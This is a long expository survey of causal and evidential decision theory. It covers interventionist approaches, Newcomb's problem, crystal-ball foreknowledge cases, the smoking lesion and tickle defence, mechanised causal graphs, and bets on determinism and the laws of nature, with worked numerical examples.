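Meek and Glymour made the case for the intervention graph in 1994, and Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock later endorsed their approach. The philosopher Reuben Stern reconstructs the argument in *The Chances of Choices*. It relies on the Causal Markov Condition, an axiom for causal graphs under which two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or the agent has evidence about a common effect. An intervention has no causes within the graph, so it should be independent of everything it does not influence, including the prediction, as long as the agent has no evidence about the intervention's effects.

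Meek and Glymour concluded that causal and evidential theorists can both use Jeffrey's formula and disagree only about which event to put into it. An agent that conditions on "I take one box" raises its credence that the box is full to 0.99, while an agent that conditions on "I intervene to take one box" keeps its credence at q. On this view, the dispute is over whether a choice is an intervention.

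An agent facing a reliable predictor has good reason to think that it isn't intervening, which is a problem for interventionist decision theories. An interventionist can reply that a choice is genuine only if nothing else in the graph causes it, and that the standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should ignore the possibility that it isn't intervening, however likely that is. This reply keeps the advice to take both boxes, but it requires the agent to plan as if it were intervening even though it is nearly certain that it isn't.

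Schwarz raises three doubts about the approach. First, suitable interventions may not exist, as in the ordinary-event graph. Almost nobody believes that robots can make choices that escape all prior causes, yet robots face decisions, and a theory of choice should apply to them. Second, an intervention in the technical sense may have nothing to do with the agent. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make it grab one box. These fluctuations are independent of its disposition, so they count as interventions, but the agent does not control them and should not evaluate its options by supposing that they occur.

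One can avoid the first doubt by deleting the rule for the act, which Pearl's procedure allows even if no event in the model could override the rule. But Stern points out that the result is then not an ordinary conditional probability, because the agent is supposing something to which it gives no probability. The resulting counterfactual is closer to Joyce's imaging than to Jeffrey's conditioning, and using it means giving up Meek and Glymour's claim that both sides can share a formula.

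Schwarz's third doubt, which he credits to Stern, concerns an agent that is unsure which causal model is correct. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. On the first, the agent has a 0.9 chance of intervening to perform a certain act and a 0.9 chance of staying healthy. On the second, both chances are 0.1. On each hypothesis, the intervention is independent of the agent's health. But if the agent supposes that it intervenes, its credence in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so its credence that it will stay healthy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it supposes that it does not intervene, its credence that it will stay healthy falls to 0.18. Under Meek and Glymour's rule, this difference favours the act, although the agent is certain that the act has no effect on its health.

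### Causal models as dependency hypotheses

Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) responds to that problem by returning to Lewis. It treats each causal model as a dependency hypothesis K, and the value of an option is

EU(A) = Σ Cr(K) Σ Cr(O | do(A) and K) · V(O)

where Cr is the agent's credence, do(A) is an intervention to perform A, the outer sum runs over causal models and the inner one over outcomes. The agent weights the two hypotheses about its health by 0.5 each, whichever option it is evaluating. Its credence that it will stay healthy is then 0.5 for both options, and the misleading correlation disappears. Stern also meant the theory to meet Joyce's complaint that Lewis's version does not apply to the small-world decisions people actually face.

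Schwarz noticed that this formula guards against misleading correlations twice, once by separating the causal models and once by using interventions. He thought the separation might be enough. In Newcomb's problem, the agent could use one model in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. In each model, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, even if the agent conditions on the act instead of intervening on it. Interventions would then be unnecessary, and Stern's theory would become Lewis's with the dependency hypotheses written as causal models.

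After a conversation with Stern, Schwarz partly withdrew this suggestion in *IDT again*. If a model gives probability 1 to a full box, the contents do not vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the contents represents no dependence. The Minimality Condition, which most users of causal models accept as an axiom, forbids such arrows. The orthodox way to represent Newcomb's problem is therefore a single model in which the contents are uncertain. With only one model, the separation has no effect, and two-boxing again depends on treating the choice as an intervention, which the agent has reason to doubt. Schwarz came to suspect that any decision theory built from causal models will sometimes recommend acting on mere correlations. To avoid this, a two-boxer has to borrow Lewis's idea that the contents are already settled one way or the other, because the standard rules for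 causal graphs do not supply it.

### Evidence about the effects of a choice

The Causal Markov Condition guarantees independence only if the agent has no evidence about what its choice will bring about. Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls a choice "exotic" when the agent does have such evidence, for instance from a crystal ball. In one of his cases, which comes from Nevin Climenhaga, a burglar will pick one of the 1,000 houses in your neighbourhood at random tonight, break down the door if necessary and steal what he can. Your crystal ball shows that your front door will be lying on the ground tomorrow. The question is whether you should kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot and wouldn't deter the burglar.

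Suppose you know that the door ends up broken, and that only you or the burglar could break it. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a burglary is worth −1,000 to you and the kick −5. If you don't kick the door, the burglar must have broken it, so not kicking is worth −1,000. If you do kick it, the chance of a burglary is 1 in 1,000, so kicking is worth −5 − 1 = −6. Meek and Glymour's rule therefore recommends the kick, even though your choice has no influence on which house the burglar picks. Your kick and the burglar's visit are correlated only because you know about the broken door, which is their common effect.

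Stern's solution is to condition on an intervention that brings the door down, independently of you and the burglar, rather than on the fact that the door will be down. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whatever you do. Not kicking is worth −1 and kicking −6, as a causal theorist would expect. Stern defends this with an idea he finds in Frank Ramsey, that deliberating agents should treat their choices as irrelevant to anything they already regard as settled. But you then have to reason from the claim that some third cause will break the door, which your evidence doesn't support.

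Stern's method is more useful when a model is too coarse to express ordinary evidence. Suppose a journal article presents a causal model in which smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and a gene also blackens the lungs but makes cancer less likely. A medical test shows that your lungs are already black. The model has no variable for their present state, so you enter the result as "my lungs will be black", which in the model is an effect of your choice. If you condition on this, abstaining becomes evidence that the gene is responsible, and so is protecting you against cancer. That seems to give you a reason to abstain, although your lungs will be black in any case and smoking could harm you only by blackening them.

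In a finer model with a variable for the present state of your lungs, the test result would come before your choice and the misleading correlation would disappear. The coarse model's advice therefore fails the stability test. If you update instead on an intervention that blackens your lungs, the coarse model gives the same advice as the finer one. That supposition is also reasonable here, since your lungs really are black for reasons unrelated to your present choice.

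### Constraints on the chances of choices

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern asks what would make Meek and Glymour's original proposal work without Lewis's formula. In Schwarz's example, the agent's credence about its health changed when it supposed an intervention, because the two hypotheses assigned the intervention different chances. If both had assigned it a chance of 0.5, the supposition would not have been evidence for either hypothesis, and the agent's credence in staying healthy would have remained at 0.5. Stern proves that, in general, if every candidate hypothesis assigns an intervention the same chance and makes it independent of some state, then the intervention is also independent of that state under the agent's overall credences.

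He considers two principles that would guarantee this. According to Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that it will take each option. Chance Indifference is stricter and requires every option to have the same chance. Both principles handle Schwarz's example, but only Chance Indifference handles the crystal ball. If you have an even chance of kicking the door before you look, seeing the broken door raises it to 0.5 / 0.5005, or about 99.9%. Under Chance Indifference, you then no longer have a genuine choice, but Chance Transparency would not rule the choice out, because you could know that figure exactly.

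Chance Indifference is hard to believe, because people's upbringing, character and genes usually make some of their choices more likely than others. It fits Newcomb's problem especially badly, since the predictor succeeds by exploiting such tendencies. Stern does not claim that the principle is true, and says that if it is false, that might begin an argument against two-boxing from within the interventionist approach. His work therefore identifies Chance Indifference as an assumption needed to combine Jeffrey's formula with causal advice, which philosophers who keep Lewis's formula or imaging don't have to accept.

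### Is foreknowledge a problem for CDT?

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow argues that cases like the crystal ball pose no new problem for CDT. He defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and is caused by the future events themselves. Knowing that it will snow next winter doesn't usually count, but knowledge from an oracle's report might.

Gallow uses "causal decision theory" for any theory that evaluates an act by combining the agent's credences and desires with a function that gives, for each possible world, what would happen if the agent performed the act. Lewis, Sobel, Joyce and others have theories of this form that use different functions. He thinks some of the supposed problems are not problems at all, others are familiar ones in a new setting, and the rest are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, which specify the function.

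In his sticker case, there are two gifts under the tree on Christmas Eve, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker that doesn't affect who gets which gift. An oracle tells you that the gift you will put the sticker on contains the toy. Suppose you put it on your own gift. What would have happened if you had put it on your sister's?

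You might hold the oracle's statement fixed, because it lies in the past. If you put the sticker on your sister's gift, Santa would then have given her the toy. If the toy is worth 1 and the coal 0, putting the sticker on your own gift is worth 1 and putting it on hers is worth 0. You might instead hold the contents of the gifts fixed and let the oracle's statement change. Each option is then worth t, your credence that Santa gave you the toy, so it doesn't matter where you put the sticker. Gallow thinks the second way of reasoning is the one relevant to rational choice. He argues that you can't hold your whole causal past fixed, because the oracle's report depends on your choice, which makes your choice part of that past.

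He says the temptation to reason the other way comes from confusing two kinds of control. You can control how confident you should be that you have the toy, but not whether you have it. Someone who had looked inside the gifts would see no point in moving the sticker.

Stern mentions a case in which existing versions of CDT disagree. You would enjoy smoking, which can cause cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells you that your lungs will blacken whatever happens. On Sobel's theory you have a reason to abstain, because smoking would have raised the chance of cancer, whereas on Lewis's you should smoke. This supports Gallow's claim that the trouble lies in the function and not in the general formula. But an agent cannot act on the general formula until it has chosen a function, so locating the trouble there does not make the decision easier. Gallow also tested Stern's method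 on agents who are certain that their evidence results from their own choice. Stern replies that such agents have no genuine choice, so it does not matter what they do, but this gives no guidance to an agent that still has to act.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

An evidential agent does not use interventions, but a change of model can have much the same effect on its advice, as it did in the earlier smoking case. In the version known as the smoking-lesion problem, the common cause of smoking and cancer is a lesion. Suppose that the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them an urge, that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and that nobody else does. In an invented population of 1,600 people, half have the lesion, and the figures are as follows:

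| | Smokers | Smokers with the lesion | Abstainers | Abstainers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 700 | 630 (90%) | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Do not feel it | 100 | 10 (10%) | 700 | 70 (10%) |
| Everyone | 800 | 640 (80%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |

An evidential agent whose model leaves out the urge uses the bottom row. With the utilities used earlier (1 for smoking without cancer, 0 for neither, −9 for both and −10 for cancer alone), smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −2. An agent that can feel the urge, and whose model includes it, should use the top row. Smoking is then worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−9) = −8, and abstaining is worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9. An agent without the urge should use the middle row, where smoking is worth 0 and abstaining −1. Smoking is better by 1 in both the top and middle rows.

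The tickle defence works here because the urge screens the act off from the lesion, so the act is no further evidence of the lesion. Eells and Huw Price are prominent defenders of this strategy. It has an advantage over Meek and Glymour's approach because the agent only has to notice its urge, and doesn't have to assume that it is free of the causes that affect everyone else.

But the urge may not fully screen off the act from the lesion. Suppose the lesion also weakens people's ability to resist the urge. Of the 720 people who have both the lesion and the urge, 630 still smoke, but only 40 of the 80 who have the urge without the lesion do. Among people with the urge, 630 of 670 smokers have the lesion, or about 94%, compared with 90 of 130 abstainers, or about 69%. Smoking is worth about −8.4 and abstaining about −6.9, so an evidential agent that feels the urge should abstain. It could try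 to restore the defence by adding a variable for its willpower, but it may not be able to observe that variable before it acts.

The same approach can make an evidential agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor relies only on the inclination people feel when they first hear about the boxes, and 99% of people follow that inclination. The agent can then infer from its own inclination whether the opaque box is full, and it should take both boxes for the same reason it would if it had looked inside.

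A defender of one-boxing can rule this out by describing the predictor differently. Stern considers a predictor who uses both the agent's inclination and whether the agent goes on to follow it, so the act remains informative even when the agent knows its inclination. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, generalizes this. He stipulates as part of the problem that nothing the agent knows, including its inclinations and how its deliberation is going, may change its credence that the prediction is correct, given the act it takes. The usual evidential argument for taking one box then applies again.

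Neal shows that many stories fail to meet this condition. In one, by Viger, Hefer and Viger, the oracle asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. The student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both. The tickle defence therefore works only for some predictors, and an evidential agent needs to know how the predictor works as well as how often it is right.

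### Graphs that include the mechanisms

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents these disagreements within one kind of graph. Each variable in the graph has a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's act is the agent's decision rule, or policy, and the predictor's mechanism depends on that policy. The graph therefore shows the policy explicitly, and the agent can still intervene on the act.

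Decision theories can be classified along two dimensions. The first is how the agent models a hypothetical choice. It can condition on the choice, treat it as a physical intervention, or treat it as a "logical" intervention that changes the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The second is whether the agent chooses an act based on what it has observed, or is updateless and chooses a rule without taking its observations into account. Functional decision theory combines logical interventions with updatelessness.

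MacDermott and colleagues compare the resulting six theories on three problems. The first is the standard Newcomb problem. The second is a version with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills the second box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. In the third, two agents with identical source code each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

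| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent boxes, million visible | Identical agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| Functional theory that uses observations | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional decision theory | One box | One box | Cooperate |

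The classification also connects each counterfactual to the evidence that would support it. To learn the values that CDT needs, an experimenter could randomly assign acts to agents like oneself, provided that the predictor could not foresee the assignments. With a fair coin, the predictor would be right only about half the time. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would instead assign decision rules before the predictor examined anyone, so the predictor could keep her 99% record. One-boxers and two-boxers can therefore both appeal to well-defined experiments, though they disagree about which one resembles the agent's choice. For logical interventions, MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn the results, even in principle.

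Their graphs also remove a contradiction from the problem with transparent boxes. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, an agent can take one box when the second box is empty and both when it is full, so any prediction the predictor acts on will be wrong. In a graph, the prediction would both cause the act and depend on it, a cycle that causal graphs do not allow. If the prediction depends on the decision rule instead, there is no cycle. The predictor only has to forecast what the agent would do on seeing a full box. This agent would take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty, and the forecast is still correct. The classification does not show which kind of supposition is rational, but it separates the question of what the graph looks like from the question of what the agent sets, which arguments about Newcomb's problem often conflate.

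### Two causal analyses from 2026

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which decision theory a policy-maker should promote in a population. The policy-maker intervenes on the theory that people follow and measures the resulting average utility. Sjölander writes the problem as a set of equations, one for each variable, and adds variables for the agent's decision theory and the agent's model of the world. He assumes that each agent's model is right about whatever the agent's theory requires the agent to calculate.

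In Newcomb's problem, he allows the decision theory to influence the prediction directly, for example through body language or brain activity. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises when the policy-maker installs CDT instead of EDT. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. EDT leads people to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough, and CDT leads them to take both. Installing CDT then gains x for each person but costs Δ × z on average, so CDT does better if

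Δ < x / z

With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.1%. If the predictor uses only people's age and education, which the intervention doesn't change, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If Δ is 0.5, EDT does better by $499,000 per person. The policy graph represents the policy-maker's intervention, since it comes before the prediction. A causal theorist can accept this calculation and still take both boxes, because someone facing the boxes can no longer choose which theory the predictor detected.

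Sjölander also proposes "personal decision theory", under which agents maximise their own counterfactual utility instead of a population average. Suppose that smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the other 40%, and that each person gets a utility of 1 from the better option and 0 from the worse one. If everyone follows the average, everyone smokes and the average utility is 0.6, but it rises to 1 if everyone knows and does what is best for them personally. Sjölander proves that his theory is the best by his measure if agents' models are correct and their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem when an agent's decision theory influences the prediction. Personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes in that problem, as CDT does. The contrast with CDT depends on defining CDT by population averages. Sjölander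 suspects that some earlier authors already had the individual's utility in mind, in which case much of the difference disappears.

Neal asks how a predictor could work. In his realistic cases, the predictor sorts people into categories by background and uses records of how others in each category chose. Its predictions can be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, though they are far from perfect. A person's background influences both the choice and the prediction, and no arrow runs from the choice to the box's contents. Neal concludes that it is rational to take both boxes.

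Neal thinks that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, as functionalists about the mind would say, then a participant cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Neal grants that this may violate the conditions of Newcomb's problem, but he argues that if the case is legitimate, CDT recommends taking one box. Suppose the participant cares only about how much the real person receives, and let s be her credence that she is the simulation. Choosing one box causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation, and loses the real person $1,000 if she is not. She should therefore take one box if s × 1,000,000 is greater than (1 − s) × 1,000, which holds once s is above about 0.1%. She still holds fixed everything she cannot influence, but in this model her choice may determine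 whether the million is there.

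## When the agent comes to believe that its choice is determined

In the ordinary-event graph, nothing could set the act independently of the agent's disposition. An agent that comes to believe in determinism thinks the whole world is like this. Laws of nature are deterministic if any two possible worlds that obey them and match at one moment also match at every other moment. Under such laws, the state of the world a century ago settles whether the agent will take one box or two.

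Once the agent believes its choice is determined, its model of the world allows only one option to follow from the same past under the same laws, where before it allowed several. The agent doesn't know which option that is, but it still has to choose, so it still asks what would happen if it took each one.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Gallow presents the difficulty as a conflict between four claims. Suppose the laws are deterministic, nothing ever breaks them, and you raise your arm. Each of the following seems true:

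1. If you had kept your arm down, no law of nature would have been broken.
2. If you had kept your arm down, the initial state of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you had kept your arm down, something that is actually true would have been false.
4. Whatever follows from things that would have been the case would also have been the case.

The actual laws and initial state together entail every truth about history, including that you raise your arm. If both would have stayed the same, then by the principle about what follows, nothing in history would have been different, which contradicts the third claim.

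Denying that anything would have been different is the least attractive response, since no outcome would then depend on your choice and CDT would value all your options equally. The principle about logical consequence holds in both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories of counterfactuals, so anyone who uses either theory must let the laws or the past vary with the act.

Lewis let the laws vary. The nearest world in which you keep your arm down matches ours until shortly before the act, when a small event occurs that our laws forbid, which philosophers call a miracle, after which everything obeys our laws. Cian Dorr and others keep the laws fixed and let the past differ all the way back. As McNamara explains, Dorr confines the difference to microscopic detail, so history on the scale people notice stays much the same.

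Which account an agent uses hardly matters in everyday decisions, because few people care about tiny violations of the laws of nature or the exact positions of atoms long ago. An evidential agent needs neither account, because it conditions on keeping its arm down, which leaves only possibilities in which the past led to that act.

### Ahmed's bets

Arif Ahmed devised bets that make the agent care about these things. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes one in which you are certain of determinism and must either raise your arm or keep it down. Let P be the proposition that yesterday's state of the world, combined with the actual laws, guarantees that you keep it down. The payoffs are:

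| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If you keep your arm down, P is true and you win $1. If you raise it, P is false and you lose $1. You know this in advance, so you should keep your arm down.

A causal agent that uses Lewis's counterfactuals instead holds its credence in P fixed at some value p, because it can't influence what happened yesterday. Raising the arm is then worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Raising the arm is worth $9 more whatever p is, by the same reasoning that favours taking both boxes. So CDT recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose, because the calculation includes a $10 prize that the agent knows it can't collect.

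In Ahmed's other bet, you are confident but not certain that a particular deterministic system of laws, L, is true. You win $1 for affirming L if it is true, or for denying L if it is false. With a credence of 0.95 in L, you should obviously affirm it. But on Lewis's account, if affirming L would win, then denying it would win too:

- Suppose you affirm L and L is true. If you had denied it, a miracle would have occurred, so L would have been false and your denial would have won.
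- Suppose you deny L, but affirming it would have won. In the nearest world where you affirm it, L is true and the past matches ours, so L and that past guarantee that you affirm it. Since you actually deny it, L must be false, and your denial wins.

You must therefore be at least as confident that denying L would win as that affirming it would. Suppose you are equally likely to affirm or deny L, whether or not it is true, and that if L is false, it would be false whatever you did. Affirming would win only if L is true and you actually affirm it, so affirming is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Denying would win in that case too, and if L is false, so it is worth 0.475 + 0.05 = 0.525. So CDT recommends denying L, even though you are 95% confident that it is true.

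Dorr's account gives sensible advice in both bets because it keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. But it fails in a case from Gallow, in which you are certain that the universe began in a particular state. One bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and a rival bet pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. If you take the $10 bet, you think the universe would have begun differently had you taken the rival, which would have paid $11. If you take the rival and win $1, you think the $10 bet would have paid nothing. The rival seems $1 better either way, so CDT recommends taking $1 instead of $10.

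According to Gallow, Dorr replies that anyone who could plausibly face such a bet would be in a situation so strange that our judgements about it are unreliable. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, answer that Newcomb's problem is also far-fetched, yet causal theorists rely on their judgements about it. This answer is fair, because it is hard to see why strangeness should make our judgements unreliable in one case and not the other.

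### Elga's proof

A causal theorist might hope that some better rule for supposing an act will give sensible advice in every such case. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that none can. He considers every theory that values an act by

U(A) = Σ P^A(w) · V(w)

where w ranges over possible worlds and P^A is the agent's probability function on the supposition that it does A. The only requirement on P^A is that it is a probability function that gives A probability 1. EDT has this form, and so do the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis and Joyce.

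The proof uses two decisions. In both, the agent has the same beliefs and can either raise its hand or keep it down. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold, which the agent thinks more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. In the law bet, the agent affirms D by raising its hand or denies D by keeping it down, and it wants only to be right. In "Newcomb on the past", the agent gains a large amount M if H is true and a small amount T if it keeps its hand down.

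H corresponds to the million in the box in Newcomb's problem. The agent cannot influence the world of 1900, and it is better off by T with its hand down whether or not H is true. A causal theorist should therefore want it to keep its hand down for any positive M and T.

If H and D are both true, the agent raises its hand. If D is true and H is false, it keeps its hand down. Any rule for supposing must therefore give probabilities of this form:

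| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing it raises its hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing it keeps its hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

In the law bet, raising the hand is worth a, and keeping it down is worth d + f. The sensible bet therefore requires a > d + f, so d must be smaller than a.

In Newcomb on the past, raising the hand is worth M(a + b), and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down is better only if a + b − d is less than T/M. For this to hold however small T/M is, a + b can't exceed d. So d must be at least as large as a, which contradicts the result for the law bet.

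Elga also shows that no such rule can leave the agent's credences in both H and D unchanged by the choice. Keeping the credence in D fixed makes a and e both equal to P(D), and keeping the credence in H fixed makes d equal to a + b, which is at least P(D). Then d + e is at least 2P(D), which is more than 1. The problem therefore does not depend on Lewis's idea of nearness or any other particular account of counterfactuals.

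An agent can accept the sensible law bet and give up the causal advice about 1900, as EDT does, or it can keep the causal advice and refuse the bet. To accept the bet and also keep the advice, it needs a theory of a different form.

### Denying that there is a decision

Joyce replies that a causal theorist need not advise someone who faces a bet on the past. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, explain that he objects to how such cases divide the possibilities. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use the states "rain" and "no rain", and determinism causes no problem. If each state also specified what the laws make the agent do, as in "rain, and the laws make me carry an umbrella", it would allow only one act, and in Joyce's view the agent would be finding out what it will do instead of choosing. An agent can use the coarser states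 in an ordinary decision, but the payoffs of Ahmed's bet on the past depend on the finer ones.

Sandgren and Williamson object that people facing such payoffs may still need advice. In one of their cases, A and B are the only acts available:

| | State 1 (determines B) | State 2 (determines A) | State 3 (determines A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Barbara is practically certain of State 2, and Ian is practically certain of State 3. It seems that Barbara should do B and Ian should do A, but Joyce's view provides no guidance for either of them. Wolfgang Schwarz's suggestion that there may be no fact about what to do in such cases has the same drawback.

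Kment's sharper objection concerns an agent that is confident of determinism but not certain. Joyce tells such an agent to compare its options assuming that determinism is false, since only then does it have a real choice. Suppose a bet on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false, while a bet on indeterminism loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, an agent that is almost certain of determinism should ignore that possibility and bet on indeterminism, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. This is hard to accept, and it suggests that an agent can't simply set determinism aside in order to deliberate.

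### Excluding outcomes that would break a law

Sandgren and Williamson keep causal reasoning but restrict which combinations of act and state the agent considers. In their example, Simone is convinced of determinism and has a credence of 0.99 in H, a proposition about the past. She can accept a bet that wins a car worth $10,000 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false. She knows that if H is true, the laws of nature guarantee that she refuses the bet. CDT values accepting it at 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90, even though she can't win the car without breaking a law of nature.

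In their theory, Selective Causal Decision Theory, Simone evaluates an act by setting aside every state in which the laws would prevent it, rescaling her credences in the remaining states, and then applying Lewis's formula. When she evaluates accepting, only the state in which H is false remains, so accepting is worth −10 and she should refuse. In Ahmed's arm bet, raising the arm is worth −1 and keeping it down is worth 1.

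The theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Even an agent that is certain of determinism doesn't know which combinations of choice and prediction the laws rule out, so it considers them all. Sandgren and Williamson deny that the theory is a version of EDT, because the agent excludes a combination when it breaks the laws, not when it is improbable.

Sandgren and Williamson leave open how sure the agent must be. Suppose it is only 99% confident that the laws would prevent it from winning the $10 in the arm bet. If exclusion requires certainty, the agent must again take the possible $10 into account and raise its arm. If 99% is enough, Sandgren and Williamson have to explain why 98.99% is not.

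Kment adds a coin toss to the arm bet. The coin landed yesterday, out of your sight, and had a 0.4 chance of heads. Raising your arm now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads, and keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. If you raise your arm, P is false, so you win only if the coin landed heads, which has a 0.4 chance. If you keep it down, P is true, so your chance of winning is 0.6. But CDT recommends raising it, because it assigns raising an expected value of 0.4 + 0.6p and keeping it down only 0.6p, where p is your credence in P. Kment argues that the selective theory makes the same bad recommendation, because either act could lawfully win or lose, which leaves no outcome to exclude.

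Sandgren and Williamson could answer by dividing the states according to both P and the coin. They could then exclude the states where P is true when evaluating a raised arm, and the states where P is false when evaluating a lowered one. This gives the right figures, 0.4 and 0.6. But an agent that divided the states only by each act's payoff would get the wrong answer, so the theory needs the right partition to pass the stability test.

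### Making the laws hold still

The selective theory does not solve Ahmed's bet on the laws, because the agent doesn't know which act L would prevent. Williamson and Sandgren offer two ways to keep L fixed in this case. One, which draws on work by Daniel Nolan, is to allow impossible worlds. If L and the past guarantee that the agent affirms L, the nearest world where the agent denies it is an impossible one in which L and the past are unchanged. They require the impossibility to be local, so that the world otherwise resembles a possible one. Affirming L would then win exactly when L is true, and would be worth 0.95.

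The second method is to read the bet as a bet on the laws of the actual world, regardless of which laws would have held had you acted differently. This reading gives the same figure without impossible worlds, and it seems closer to what a physicist means by endorsing a theory. But someone could insist on betting on the laws that would hold given the act. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a coherent decision, because the dependency hypotheses would themselves depend on what you do. This makes the second method less general than the first.

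In a 2014 blog post, Schwarz explored incomplete or inconsistent outcomes, but worried about how to assign a value to a contradiction. On Williamson and Sandgren's view, the agent assigns utilities to impossible worlds according to the outcomes that hold in them, so a world in which it wins $1 is worth $1. This is enough for these bets, though the agent must compare situations that couldn't occur.

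Keeping the laws and the past fixed brings back the problem with the arm bet. Williamson and Sandgren give a simpler case, a bet that costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't. Refusing costs nothing. If you are 90% confident that you will refuse, CDT values taking the bet at 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $10 = $89, although no one who takes it can win. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their treatment of the laws with the selective theory, which excludes the $100 payoff. Kment objects that two separate repairs don't give a unified explanation of what went wrong.

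### Kment's weighting of EDT and CDT

In Kment's own explanation, an agent should hold fixed all the facts that its decision does not causally affect, and should evaluate each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with them. These facts include the laws and, unless causes can work backwards, the past. Lewis's counterfactuals break this rule because they describe worlds in which some of these facts are different.

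If the unaffected facts determine the act, the only worlds left to consider when evaluating an option are those in which the agent was always going to take it, so the agent should use EDT. If they leave every option possible, it should use CDT. An agent that is unsure should use a weighted average:

U(A) = P(Det | A possible) · EDT value given Det + P(not Det | A possible) · CDT value given not Det

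Here Det is the proposition that the unaffected facts determine the act, and "A possible" means that A is compatible with those facts. In Ahmed's arm bet, the agent is certain of Det, so it uses EDT and keeps its arm down. In the coin version, the formula gives 0.4 and 0.6.

Kment's theory no longer recommends two-boxing when the agent is certain of determinism, because the agent then uses EDT. If the agent is certain that the past makes its choice 99.99% probable but leaves both options possible, it uses CDT and takes both boxes. The advice therefore changes abruptly between 99.99% probability and full determination. Kment replies that the agent's relevant beliefs also change abruptly, because only full determination makes an option possible if and only if the agent takes it.

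Even a small credence in determinism can change the advice. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or two and gives the opaque box an even chance of being full, whether or not determinism is true. Kment's formula then favors one-boxing once the agent's credence in determinism exceeds about 0.2%. Few people who have thought about determinism are 99.8% confident that it is false, so in practice the theory is much closer to EDT than its even-handed form suggests.

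It can also recommend denying a law that the agent believes. In another of Kment's cases, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to L being true and making the agent deny L, 0.1 to L being true and making the agent affirm L, and 0.3 to L being false and both acts being possible. The agent can affirm L only in the last two scenarios, so affirming is worth 0.1/0.4, or one quarter. The agent can deny L only in the first and last, so denying is worth 0.3/0.9, or one third. The agent should therefore deny L despite being 70% confident that it is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it is hard to reconcile with the thought that made Ahmed's original law bet so persuasive.

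### Changing the rules for counterfactuals

Gallow gives up the principle that whatever follows from things that would have been the case would also have been the case. He evaluates counterfactuals in causal models. In one model, the variables are which bet you take, whether a miracle occurs, and how much you win. Your choice has no influence on whether a miracle occurs, so that variable keeps its value when you change the bet. A similar model holds the initial state of the universe fixed. So if you had bet differently, the laws would have been unbroken and the past would have been the same, but it doesn't follow that you would have made the same bet.

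With these counterfactuals, an agent that is certain of how the universe began takes the $10 bet, and it also bets sensibly on whether a miracle will occur. However, it can't always rely on what two true answers about an option jointly imply. Gallow also grants that writing down a model proves nothing, since anyone could write one in which cutting your toenails decides an election. He therefore needs an independent account of when a model correctly represents the causal facts, and he sketches one. The arm bet may remain a problem. If P is another variable that the choice doesn't influence, holding it fixed makes raising the arm $9 better again.

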